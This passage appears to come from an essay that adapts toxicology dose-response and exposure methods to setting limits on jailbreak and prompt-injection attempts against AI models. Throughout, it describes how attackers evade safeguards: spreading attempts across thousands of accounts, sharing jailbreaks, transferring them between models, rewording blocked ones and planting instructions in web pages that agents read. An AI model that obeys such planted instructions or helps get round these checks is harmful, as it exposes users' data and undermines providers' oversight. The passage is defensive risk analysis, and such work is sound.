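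Long chains can also stop being an obstacle when models improve. The same paper reports that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, averaged 11 steps of a simulated 32-step attack on a company network and never finished in 15 runs. Claude Mythos Preview, released the following April, finished six of ten runs, which would require a success rate of about 98.4% per step if all the steps were equally hard. These tests measured what the models could do, not how well they resisted attackers, but they show that an apparent threshold can disappear within months.

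A provider should therefore assume there is no threshold unless it can identify the rule that blocks the action or the separate successes the harm requires.

### As low as reasonably achievable

If no dose is completely safe, regulators can require people to keep reducing exposure even after meeting the limit. American hospitals and nuclear plants have had to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) for about 50 years. Britain has a similar principle, "as low as reasonably practicable", which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) traces to a 1974 workplace safety law.

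Many industries use two thresholds to decide what risk is tolerable. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

An AI provider under such a rule would have to fix a weakness that was easy to fix, even if its model was within the limit on attack effort. Harder cases would depend on what counts as reasonable. For example, the later version of Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 4.6 raised far fewer false alarms but may have stopped slightly fewer attacks. It would be debatable whether blocking those few attacks justified going back to the older version. Koessler and colleagues note that critics find the British principle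 vague and blame it for excessive caution.

The NRC now makes a similar complaint about ALARA. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the agency to reconsider ALARA and the linear no-threshold model. The order was part of a plan to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050, partly to supply AI data centres. According to the order, the existing approach lacked a "sound scientific basis", although the agency had rejected petitions against the model as recently as 2021. Bogen objects that the order cited no supporting evidence and changed a scientific assumption to enable a policy.

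Opponents of the model can cite Idaho National Laboratory's *Reevaluation of Radiation Protection Standards*, which concludes that current rules may be too conservative because studies of exposed people have consistently failed to find significant harm below 10,000 millirem at low dose rates. An American receives roughly that dose from natural sources in 30 years.

However, such studies could easily miss a real effect. Under the usual no-threshold estimates, a dose of 10,000 millirem would raise a person's chance of dying of cancer by about half a percentage point. If 20% of people die of cancer anyway, researchers would need about 100,000 people in each group, exposed and unexposed, for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. For a tenth of the dose, they would need about 10 million in each group.

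The NRC's proposal, published in July 2026, would drop ALARA but keep the linear no-threshold model, although the model would apply more narrowly (National Law Review, *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules*, 2026). The dose limits would stay the same. In place of ALARA, employers would have to take specified measures that become stricter as workers' doses approach the limits. The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that it was "just removing the ambiguity" (McDermott, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, 2026).

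Critics such as the Union of Concerned Scientists, in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk*, point out that the NRC has confirmed the science behind the no-threshold model while proposing to remove the protection that follows from it. If there is no threshold, a worker just below the limit runs a greater risk than one far below it, and under ALARA employers must reduce that risk. The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA, but the NRC's rule was still only a proposal in late August, when Brumfiel (2026) reported on it in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*.

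### Who chooses the tolerable risk

The NRC and its critics can agree on the shape of the curve and still disagree about what employers should do. The Red Book committee wanted to keep such scientific and policy questions separate. Bogen argues that mixing them damages both, because assessors tailor their findings to policy goals and policymakers pass off their choices as science. Bogen's recent example is the EPA, whose deputy administrator told staff to stop using the programme that had assessed the dangers of chemicals for nearly 40 years. The agency's policy offices would do the assessments instead.

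AI developers usually both assess the risk and decide whether to accept it. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators should ideally set the tolerable level, since most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. If a developer has to set the level, fixing it before the test makes it harder to raise it afterwards to fit the result. But a level fixed in advance also gives the developer a reason to produce a low risk estimate.

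Regulators have mostly copied their risk limits from other industries or countries. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report acceptable annual probabilities ranging from 1 in a million, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion, for tunnels and fixed installations in Switzerland. An AI regulator could find a precedent for almost any number in that range. In 1991 the NRC made a more direct comparison. It set the dose limit for radiation workers so that their risk of fatal cancer roughly matched the risk of death in other jobs.

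The total risk a limit allows depends on which hazards it covers as well as on its number. American rocket regulators once limited the risk from each of three launch hazards to 30 in a million, then replaced those limits with a combined limit of 100 in a million for all three. A developer who accepted a 1% success rate for each of ten independent kinds of attack would be accepting an almost 10% chance that at least one succeeds.

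Some critics doubt that better numbers would settle what risk is tolerable. Bogen cites the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who feared that constantly refining the estimates would become a permanent excuse for delay, and the risk consultant Peter Sandman, who thought experts paid too little attention to what makes the public angry. People may tolerate a small risk they chose but reject a smaller one that a company imposed on them.

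### From a tolerable risk to a number of attempts

Most AI developers' safety policies use capability thresholds, such as the ability to give serious help with a biological weapon, to decide when a model needs stronger protection. Koessler and colleagues recommend deriving these thresholds from a tolerable level of risk, but relying mainly on the capability thresholds in practice because estimates of AI risk are unreliable. A capability threshold determines when a model needs safeguards but not how much attack they have to withstand, which a dose-response limit could specify.

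Suppose a regulator tolerates a 0.01% chance per year that a model enables a particular disaster. Ten capable attackers try each year, and one successful jailbreak in a hundred leads to the disaster. The tolerable success rate per attacker is then about:

0.0001 ÷ (10 × 0.01) = 0.1%

The developer would use 0.1% as the benchmark response, instead of the 10% that toxicologists use, and find the number of attempts at which the curve reaches it. If the response at a single attempt already exceeds 0.1%, no limit on attempts will be low enough and the developer needs better safeguards. The tolerable risk is a political choice, and the other two inputs are hard to estimate, but the calculation at least shows where each one is used.

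*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses a related formula:

expected harm = number of attacks × chance of success × harm per success

Under the paper's illustrative figures for cyberattacks, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what an unrestricted public service gives them to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. The paper lists resistance to jailbreaks as one of the things auditors would have to measure to check a claim to have met that limit. A dose-response curve would provide that measurement at the level of effort attackers actually spend.

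The curve would also prevent the formula from being misapplied to repeated attempts on one victim. The formula assumes independent attacks, so it works only when the attacks are on different victims. For Opus 4.5, multiplying 100 attempts by the first-attempt success rate of 4.7% gives 4.7 expected successes per goal, but attackers achieved only 63% of goals. If the harm can happen only once, as when a secret leaks, the formula overstates the expected harm about sevenfold. The formula does, however, include the severity of the harm, which a curve of success rates leaves out.

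The proposals also differ in how they treat uncertainty. To test whether a model's added risk is below a threshold, Raman and colleagues suggest comparing the threshold with either the average risk estimate or the upper end of its confidence interval. If the interval overlaps the threshold, they want a larger sample. Using the upper end resembles how toxicologists use a BMDL, since a low estimate of the dose that causes harm corresponds to a high estimate of the risk at a given dose.

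*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* instead bases its lowest cyber threshold on the lower confidence bound of a model's completion rate for the 32-step attack. The threshold applies once that bound is above zero, which takes only one success. A model that truly succeeds 5% of the time would stay below the threshold in 60% of ten-run tests but in only 8% of 50-run tests. The paper requires testers to fix the number of runs in advance, which stops them from adjusting it to suit the results, but a small fixed number would still favour the developer. An upper bound would reward the developer for testing more, as a BMDL does.

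Companies that follow the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, set their own criteria for acceptable risk, normally as measurable tiers of capability. They apply these criteria with a safety margin for uncertainty in their tests and safeguards, but the Code doesn't specify the size of the margin. It also calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found no consensus on what the state of the art is.

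As a rule of thumb for open-weight models, Raman and colleagues suggest setting the threshold about halfway to the abilities of a human expert. Like the original factor of 100, this rule rests on judgement rather than data. A dose-response limit would let a developer express the margin in attempts. If the lower bound on the benchmark dose is 200 attempts and the limit is 20, the margin is tenfold, and a regulator could ask what evidence supports each part of it.

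## Estimating real attack volume and setting the limit

A developer can't judge a limit of 20 attempts per attacker without knowing how many attackers there are and how often each one tries. Toxicologists face an equivalent question and answer it with an exposure assessment, surveying what people eat and measuring how much of the substance the food contains. An AI provider has a log of every request, but the log doesn't show which requests were attacks.

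### The margin of exposure

Assessors divide the point of departure by the estimated exposure to get the margin of exposure. Ethyl carbamate, a carcinogen in some foods and alcoholic drinks, has a BMDL of 0.3 mg/kg per day, or 18 milligrams a day for a 60-kilogram person. According to *Ethyl carbamate in Swedish and American smokeless tobacco products*, people take in at most about 1 microgram a day from food other than alcoholic drinks, which gives a margin of at least about 18,000.

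For substances that damage genes and cause cancer, the European Food Safety Authority considers exposure to be of low concern when the margin is 10,000 or more. Bennekou, Allende and colleagues (2025) explain in *Statement on the use and interpretation of the margin of exposure approach* that this number is 100 × 100. The first 100 is the usual allowance for differences between species and between people. The second allows for differences in how people's cells repair DNA and control their growth, and for the BMDL being a dose that has an effect. Before 2005, the standard advice was to keep exposure as low as reasonably achievable, which gave regulators no way to decide which substance to tackle first.

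The margin ranks substances, but Bennekou and colleagues stress that it doesn't directly measure risk and that regulators make the final judgement. The authority also holds that, in principle, nobody should deliberately add such substances to food. Its benchmark mainly helps regulators deal with contaminants already in food. A developer releases a model on purpose, so a large margin would justify the risk less well than it does for a contaminant.

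The threshold of 10,000 doesn't apply to attacks, because it is based on animal studies and a 10% response, but the ratio is still easy to calculate. For Claude Opus 5, the fitted curve for prompt injection reached a 1% response after about six attempts. Dividing six by the number of attempts an attacker makes gives a margin of 6 for one attempt and 0.4 for 15. A margin below 1 means the attacker has passed the point of departure.

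The result also depends on which attacker the developer considers. Suppose 9,900 people try once and 100 people try 1,000 times each. The average is 11 attempts, but nobody makes close to that number. The persistent 1% make more than nine-tenths of all attempts, and their margin is 0.006. European regulators address this problem by looking at the most exposed people. According to *Retrospective cumulative dietary risk assessment of craniofacial alterations by residues of pesticides*, member states agreed on a combined margin of 100 at the 99.9th percentile of exposure for pesticides that cause the same kind of harm. (Two pesticides with margins of 200 each have a combined margin of 100.) An AI provider would likewise need to estimate how many attempts its most persistent attackers make.

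### What a developer can count

The most direct way to estimate attack volume is to count the requests that a classifier flags. In a hypothetical example, a service receives a billion requests, of which 100,000 are attacks. Its classifier catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary requests. It therefore flags 90,000 attacks and about a million harmless requests, so only about one flag in twelve is an attack. Reviewers can correct for this by reading a sample of the flagged requests. The 10,000 missed attacks are harder to find because they make up only one in 100,000 of the remaining requests. Reviewers would have to read about 300,000 of those for a 95% chance of seeing one.

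Of these counts, Anthropic regularly publishes totals only for banned accounts. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. In earlier editions of the page, it reported 1.1 million for the second half of 2024 (February 2025 edition), 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (August 2025 edition), and 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 (January 2026 edition).

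The eightfold rise in bans in 2026 doesn't show that attacks rose as much, because Anthropic also bans people for breaking its terms of service or, as its *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains, for opening an account in an unsupported country. Better detection or more users would also raise the total. If one banned account in a thousand belonged to someone attempting a jailbreak, the 2026 total would include 11,400 such accounts, and if the share were one in ten, it would include 1.14 million. Nothing Anthropic has published narrows that range. It granted 42,000 of 398,000 appeals, but those figures don't help much because most banned users never appealed.

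Developers offer bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses. These reports show that an attack works but not how often people use it. A lack of reports may only mean that the bounty hasn't opened yet. For example, Anthropic was still setting up the prompt injection bounty for Opus 5 when it published the model's system card in July 2026.

For prompt injection, researchers can also search for the planted instructions. In April 2026 Google described a search of a public web archive that holds two to three billion pages in each monthly snapshot. Its researchers searched for phrases typical of injections, had a Gemini model classify the results and then checked them by hand. Most of the early matches were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection. Malicious matches grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but most of the injections looked like pranks or experiments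 and were unlikely to work. The archive leaves out most social media, and Google reported the growth but not the number of malicious pages. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* adds that the security company Forcepoint found the same templates on several websites, a sign of organised tooling.

To measure the dose, the provider would have to count how often its agents read malicious pages. Even a complete count of the pages themselves would not give the dose, because a page that no agent reads causes no exposure, and Anthropic points out that a single planted instruction can compromise every agent that processes it.

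Competition data are much more detailed and help estimate how often attacks succeed, but they don't measure how many attacks a deployed model will face. Gray Swan's public prompt injection competition, for example, produced about 272,000 attempts because the organisers recruited people to attack.

### What stays hidden

A provider can estimate how many attacks it misses by sending known attacks through ordinary accounts and checking which ones its monitoring detects. This works only for attacks the provider already knows about.

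Attackers can also split their work among many accounts so that each looks harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers of copying Claude's abilities by training their models on its answers. It attributes over 16 million exchanges to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account. One reselling network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed in unrelated customers' requests and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. These campaigns were not jailbreaks, and nobody has published comparable figures for jailbreaks. But under a cap of 15 attempts per account, a network of 20,000 accounts could make 300,000 attempts.

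If the developer releases the model's weights, attackers can run copies on their own computers, where the developer can't see or limit their attempts.

### A limit for each attacker

The first way to set a limit is the toxicologists' own. With a point of departure of 6 attempts and the conventional factor of 100:

6 ÷ 100 = 0.06 of an attempt

Attempts come in whole numbers, so only a cap of zero can meet a limit of 0.06 attempts, and that means withdrawing the service. Any factor above 6, not just the factor of 100, gives a limit below one attempt. This includes the factor of 10 that might remain after thorough testing.

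Even with a 10% response instead of 1%, the two curves fitted to the Opus 5 results would still give different limits, half an attempt and eight attempts.

The success rate itself has to fall. The table shows how far it must fall from the 0.2% measured for Opus 5, assuming that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the developer keeps the factor of 100.

| Attempts to allow per attacker | Point of departure needed | Success rate needed per attempt | Reduction from 0.2% | Failures in a row needed to show it |
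|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.01% | 20-fold | 30,000 |
| 15 | 1,500 | 0.0007% | 300-fold | 450,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.0001% | 2,000-fold | 3 million |

The first row is demanding but feasible for an automated test. An attacker with a script could use up the effort allowed by the last row in minutes.

### A limit for the whole deployment

A toxicologist's exposure limit is the same for a village and a country, because it protects each person separately. An AI provider also has to consider the total, since every success may harm someone else. Suppose 10,000 attackers each pursue one goal and make 15 attempts at the rates measured for Opus 5:

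10,000 × 2.0% = 200 successes

A cap of one attempt each would leave:

10,000 × 0.2% = 20 successes

The cap removes 14 of every 15 attempts but only nine of every ten successes, because the first attempt is slightly more likely to succeed than later ones. An attacker with 15 accounts can make as many attempts as before the cap.

The figure of 10,000 attackers is invented, and the expected number of successes is proportional to it. To expect no more than one success from 10,000 attackers who each try once, the provider would need a success rate of at most 0.01%. With a million attackers, it would need at most 0.0001%. A model can therefore exceed its limit by becoming popular and attracting more attackers, even if neither the model nor the attacks change.

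The two calculations also assume that each prompt injection attacker has a quota. But the attacker needs no account, and the attempt happens when a user's agent opens an email or web page containing the injection. A cap would have to apply to the source, for example by blocking a sender after the first suspicious message. Limiting how many pages each user's agent can read would mostly restrict the potential victims.

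### Controls on the dose and on the curve

Some controls reduce the number of attempts, while others make each attempt less likely to succeed.

| Control | What it reduces | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Attempts per account | Attackers use more accounts or more time |
| Account ban | Attempts after detection | Attackers avoid detection or replace the account |
| Restricted access | Number of attackers | Attackers use front companies, stolen accounts or insiders |
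| Safety training | Success rate per attempt | An update can weaken it, and too much makes the model refuse legitimate requests |
| Classifier | Success rate per attempt | It misses unfamiliar attacks and blocks some legitimate work |

The effectiveness of bans depends on how well the provider detects attacks. Suppose a jailbreak succeeds on 0.2% of attempts, and the provider detects 20% of the failures and bans the account whenever it does. Each account then has about a 1% chance of success before it is banned. If the provider detects only 2% of a more careful attacker's failures, the chance rises to 9%. With 100 accounts, even the less careful attacker would have a 63% chance of at least one success. The cost of a new account therefore matters as much as the speed of the ban, which is a reason to check customers' identities.

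Classifiers lower the success rate when they block requests, and they give the provider grounds for a ban when they log them. Anthropic runs probes that check what an agent reads for planted instructions. In Gray Swan's adaptive coding test of Opus 5 with reasoning switched on, the probes cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 0.56% to 0.18% and the number of broken scenarios from 13 to 4 out of 40. If the same threefold reduction applied to the deployment example, the 20 successes under a one-attempt cap would fall to about six. This is a much smaller reduction than the 20-fold one in the first row of the earlier table.

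In some products, Anthropic adds a second classifier that blocks dangerous outgoing actions, so an attacker has to get past both. The reductions multiply only if the classifiers' errors are independent, and an instruction that looks like ordinary office work might pass both for the same reason.

Developers also loosen classifiers on purpose. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 blocked a lot of defensive security work, so Anthropic let Opus 5 search source code for vulnerabilities at all access levels. Such a change can be reasonable, but it alters which answers count as harmful, so the developer has to redraw the curve.

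### A safety case based on attackers' time

A limit on attempts does not account for what attackers do after they succeed. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) connects testers' effort to expected harm. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's example concerns novices with less than $30,000 who spend over two weeks trying to cause a large-scale harm.

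Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Testers try to get the model to answer them usefully, and the developer plots the number of requests each tester gets answered against the hours spent. This is a dose-response curve with working time as the dose. The system card for Opus 5 gives a few isolated data points. One outside company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 100 hours on the model's cyber safeguards and completed one of the example tasks, while another, 10a Labs, spent about 16 hours and completed none.

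Clymer and colleagues handle bans separately, because constantly banning testers would slow their search for weaknesses. The developer leaves the accounts open, tells testers when they would have been banned, and adds the time it would take to get a new account. A second team measures that time by trying to get past the identity checks. This separates the effect of bans from the model's resistance to attack, whereas a single attack success rate would combine the two.

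The next step is to calculate how the delay changes the chance of causing harm. If a novice makes Q requests a day and needs E(r) extra days to get r requests past the safeguards, then:

chance of success after r/Q + E(r) days with safeguards = chance after r/Q days without them

The expected harm per year is:

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the number of projects that novices start each year, D is the damage from a success, p(t) is the chance of success after t days, and f(t) is the distribution of how long novices persist. The developer subtracts the harm that would happen without the AI model.

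Suppose 100 novices start such a project each year. With an unprotected model, the project takes 30 days, 40 novices persist that long, and a tenth of those succeed, which makes four successes. If the safeguards add 60 days and only five novices persist for 90, the expected number of successes falls to 0.5. If 0.2 successes a year would be expected without AI, the protected model adds 0.3 a year, compared with 3.8 for the unprotected one.

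In this method, f(t) serves as the exposure assessment. Nobody has to cap the dose, because most attackers give up when the work takes too long. Clymer and colleagues build in caution by requiring testers who are more skilled on average than the novices and by choosing pessimistic values elsewhere, rather than by applying uncertainty factors. They call the result a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, most of which come from surveys of experts. Too much caution can also lead to repeated false alarms, which would burden developers for no benefit.

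For slow, severe misuse, this is a better basis for a decision than a limit of 0.06 of an attempt. The developer can use it to work out how much delay the safeguards must cause, and can see the estimate change when the safeguards improve. But it covers only novices, and it works only when the harm takes weeks. In one simulation, a jailbreak that defeated all the safeguards took three months to push the risk over the threshold, which left time for the developer to respond within a month. For faster harms, such as an agent obeying a planted instruction and leaking a secret in seconds, the success rate on the first few attempts remains the more useful measure.

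### The multiplier for release conditions

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* accounts for attackers' access by multiplying expected harm by a factor that depends on how the model is released, with ordinary public access set to 1.

| Release condition | Low-skill attackers | State-level attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Public access | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.60 | 0.45 |
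| Access for vetted customers | 0.001 | 0.090 |
| Internal use only | about 0 | about 0 |

Vetting excludes most low-skill attackers, but a state can pose as a legitimate customer. Filters are assumed to work better against skilled attackers, which is odd because skilled attackers should find them easier to evade. The paper describes all these numbers as uncited assumptions that auditors would have to replace with measurements. If they hold, filters would reduce the expected annual harm from a highly capable cyber model from $67.9 billion to $39.3 billion, still far above the paper's $1 billion reference point.

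The multiplier breaks down into measurable parts:

multiplier = access × capability retained × throughput × detection failure + leakage

Attack tests could supply evidence for some of these. But the formula makes harm proportional to throughput, so it overstates the benefit of a cap when attackers repeat attempts on the same goals. Cutting attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 from 100 to 10 per goal would count as a tenfold reduction in harm, although the success rate would fall by a little under half. A provider would also have to avoid counting a ban twice, once as lower throughput and again as better detection.

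### What to review, and when to reopen the limit

A reviewer should be able to recalculate the limit from the developer's records and see which inputs are measurements and which are guesses.

| Record | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|
| Attempts and successes for each goal, with the versions of the model, safeguards and judge | Whether the data support the point of departure |
| Estimated number of attackers and their attempts, including the most persistent | Whether the exposure estimate covers more than the average attacker |
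| Share of known attacks that monitoring misses | How far the count of flagged requests falls short |
| Time and cost of replacing a banned account, and error rates of identity checks | Whether a cap on accounts limits attackers |
| Customers exempt from classifiers, and recent changes to the filters | Whether the tested safeguards are the ones in use |
| Evidence for each uncertainty factor, and the date and author of the tolerable risk | Whether anyone adjusted the limit to fit the result |

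Some of this evidence would help attackers, so a developer might show it to an auditor without publishing it.

The limit also needs continuing review. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". Clymer and colleagues propose keeping testers at work throughout deployment, letting them buy jailbreaks on black markets as real attackers might, and requiring the developer to correct a dangerous trend within a month. They chose a month arbitrarily, and the right deadline depends on how fast the harm can happen.

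Some events should prompt an immediate review of the limit. A new model, a looser filter or a new tool for the agent makes the old dose-response curve out of date. A jump in the estimated number of attackers changes the deployment calculation even if the curve stays the same. A successful attack of a kind missing from the tests undermines both the curve and the calculation. The developer could judge the urgency of a newly reported jailbreak by the four criteria Anthropic uses: how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily people can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it.

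A new model's limit has to be ready on the day of release. When Anthropic released a model during one of the copying campaigns, it saw the company behind the campaign redirect nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If the weights leak, revising the limit achieves little. A developer that plans to publish the weights should therefore assess the model as if attackers had unlimited attempts and faced no outside safeguards.

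## Where the analogy fails: attackers who learn and share

A toxicologist can measure a solvent's dose-response curve this year and still use it in ten years, because neither the solvent nor the rats will have changed much. Attackers, however, change their methods when a model refuses them, and they tell one another what worked. The developer may also replace the model within months. Some of these differences only require a more complicated dose-response study, but others make a limit on attempts the wrong kind of rule.

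### Attackers who learn from failure

Most curves that researchers fit to attack data assume that one attempt has no effect on the next. Suppose an attacker's first attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and each failure teaches the attacker enough to add 0.01 percentage points to the next attempt's chance. The attacker then has a 1.4% chance of succeeding within ten attempts and a 45% chance within 100. Testers who stopped at ten attempts and fitted a one-hit curve would forecast only a 13.5% chance within 100 attempts.

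Biologists have measured a similar error. The bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* kills caterpillars partly with a toxin that punctures the gut, which helps every bacterium present. In *Bacterial Cooperation Causes Systematic Errors in Pathogen Risk Assessment*, Cornforth, Matthews and colleagues (2015) fitted the standard curves, which assume that each bacterium acts alone, to results at high doses. When extended to the next lower dose, the curves overestimated deaths by 87% in one experiment and 160% in another. AI testers extrapolate upward, so attackers' learning makes the forecast too low instead. Cooperation may be unusual among pathogens. *Transmission and dose–response experiments for social animals* reports that the evidence generally favours independent action, although researchers have tested it directly in only a handful of cases.

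The evidence that human attackers learn is weaker than one might expect. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses Gray Swan's public contest, in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Participants saw each response before trying again, yet the share of attempts that succeeded stayed roughly constant for every model. Against a few models, successes came faster between about the 4,000th and 9,000th attempts, possibly because people had found a good strategy and were reusing it. The roughly constant rate doesn't rule out learning, since participants may have moved to harder scenarios as they improved.

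Attackers' prior knowledge seems to matter more. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the full report behind FAR.AI's rankings, compared 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques with 500 chosen by an experienced tester. It called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one domain, such as explosives or cyberattacks. On Grok 4.5, the tester's combinations were universal 77% of the time and the random ones 6.3%. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The tester hadn't tailored the combinations to any model, so the difference came from past experience.

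The best reply is to draw a separate curve for each kind of attacker. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) offer a systematic way to do this in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They tested over 600 pairs of attacking and target models, with up to 25 attempts per goal. Against most targets, attack success followed an S-shaped curve based on the gap between the attacker's and the target's scores on a general knowledge test. This is a dose-response curve with the attacker's ability as the dose. Four early Llama models were much harder to attack than their scores predicted, so factors other than ability also matter.

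Fitting a separate curve for each class of attacker restores some of the method's accuracy, but each limit then applies only to that class. The release of a stronger open-weight model can also make a limit obsolete the same day, because attackers can use the new model against older ones that haven't changed.

### Attackers who share

Suppose a working jailbreak takes 5,000 attempts to find and one attempt to repeat. If 1,000 people each had to find it for themselves, they would make 5 million attempts. If the first person to find it publishes it, the whole group needs only 5,999 attempts, or about six each on average. Each of the other 999 people needs a dose of only one attempt, so no per-person cap above zero would stop them.

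A cap may not prevent the discovery either. If each attempt has a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding the jailbreak and the provider allows 20 attempts per person, each person has a 0.4% chance of finding it. A thousand people make 20,000 attempts, and the chance that at least one person finds it is 98%.

In the prompt injection contest, a few people discovered attacks that worked widely. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from one participant, that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

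Attacks also transfer from one model to another. The 44 sampled attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the contest, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports that tasks hijacked on GPT-5 were also hijacked on other models 82.5% of the time, on average. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses. An attacker can therefore make the 5,000 attempts on one model and a single attempt on another, whose provider never sees the earlier attempts.

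Attacks transfer much less well from weaker models to more robust ones. Of the sampled attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, 0% worked on Opus 4.5. The developer of the most robust model therefore faces less risk from attacks that people find on other models.

Providers can block an attack once it becomes public, but blocking one wording doesn't remove the underlying weakness. Timm and colleagues rewrote published jailbreaks because they expected the exact wording to have stopped working, and many of the rewritten versions succeeded. To account for attackers sharing what they learn, a provider needs to know how quickly it can block a new attack and its variants, which a dose-response curve can't show.

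### Every copy fails together

A dose of solvent may harm only 1% of people because people differ in susceptibility. Copies of a model are identical, so an attack that works on one user's agent will probably work on many others. It won't work every time, because replies vary at random. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again.

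Suppose 10,000 agents each read a web page with a planted instruction. If every agent has an independent 0.2% chance of obeying, about 20 will obey on any such page. Suppose instead that one page in 500 contains an instruction that every agent obeys, while the other 499 have no effect. The average is still 20 agents per page, so testers who calculate a benchmark dose from the average success rate will get the same result, but the harm now reaches 10,000 users at once. Farmers run a similar risk when they plant a whole field with a single clone, because one disease can destroy the entire crop.

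The individuals in an attack curve are goals or scenarios, which do differ, so the curve can estimate a success rate. It doesn't show how many users one success would affect. The provider would have to estimate separately how many agents could read the same malicious page before anyone blocked it. Identical copies have an advantage over people, because one fix can protect every copy the provider hosts.

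### Harm that depends on the attacker

Toxicologists often measure an early sign of harm, such as a change in a liver enzyme, instead of waiting for disease. Counting harmful outputs is similar, but the link between the enzyme and disease is much the same in every animal, whereas the damage from a jailbreak depends on what a person decides to do with the output. A thousand successes by curious teenagers may do less damage than one by a capable terrorist. Illness also gives people a reason to stop drinking contaminated water, but attackers have no such reason when their victims are other people.

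The harm from each success can grow even if the curve stays the same. Timm and colleagues cite research showing that jailbreaks used to make a model's answers less capable, but that this effect disappears as models improve. An attacker may therefore gain more from one success today than a few years ago. For agents, the harm depends on what the user has allowed them to do. Anthropic considers prompt injection especially dangerous when a model can both read private data and act on the user's behalf. Taking away either permission would reduce the harm, even if the model obeyed planted instructions just as often.

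Developers can fix this part of the analogy by extending the calculation from the model's output to the harm it eventually causes, as Clymer and colleagues do in their safety case. The resulting estimate of harm is much less certain than the measured curve.

### Borrowing from infectious disease

Pathogens multiply, unlike poisons, and microbiologists have adapted dose-response methods to them. Like the one-hit model, their curves usually assume that a single organism can be enough to cause infection, which *Advancing risk assessment* describes as more plausible than a minimum infectious dose. *Dose-response relationships for environmentally mediated infectious disease transmission models* (Brouwer, Weir and colleagues, 2017) puts such curves inside a model of an outbreak. Infected people release pathogens into the environment, other people take them in, and the dose-response curve gives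 the chance that they become infected. Whether an outbreak grows depends on the reproduction number, the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible. If it is below 1, a small outbreak dies out.

For jailbreaks, a case would be a person who has a working attack. If each person passes the attack on to two others before the provider blocks it, 2,047 people have it after ten rounds. If the provider acts sooner and each person passes it on to only 0.5 others on average, the expected total is two people. Modeling the spread this way solves much of the problem that sharing creates for the analogy, because the provider can set a target for how quickly it blocks attacks.

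The repair requires data on how jailbreaks spread, which providers mostly lack. Even with good data, the forecast could be far off. Brouwer and colleagues found that dose-response curves that fit the same experiments equally well can predict very different outbreaks, because results at middle and high doses don't determine the risk at low ones. They also used a 1993 outbreak of the parasite *Cryptosporidium* in Milwaukee to show that measuring pathogens in the environment helps estimate how infectious they are. A provider could similarly monitor the forums where people exchange jailbreaks, though it would miss private forums.

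Jailbreaks also spread and disappear more suddenly than diseases. One popular post can reach 100,000 people in a day without any chain of personal contacts, and one update can block a jailbreak on every hosted copy of a model. But if the weights are public, old copies remain vulnerable. The outbreak model also leaves out attackers' ability to work out why an attempt failed, which pathogens don't have.

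### Resistance and curves that expire

Even without new attackers, a measured dose-response curve applies only to the model version tested. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran single-message attacks and attacks that adapt over several steps on Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, using the same 7,826 harmful requests. The overall success rate rose from 2.72% to 8.19%. It rose from 0.42% to 7.63% for single-message attacks, but only from 5.02% to 8.75% for adaptive attacks. On child-safety requests, the success rate of adaptive attacks nearly halved. Using a single factor to adjust for model updates would hide the fact that some rates rose while others fell.

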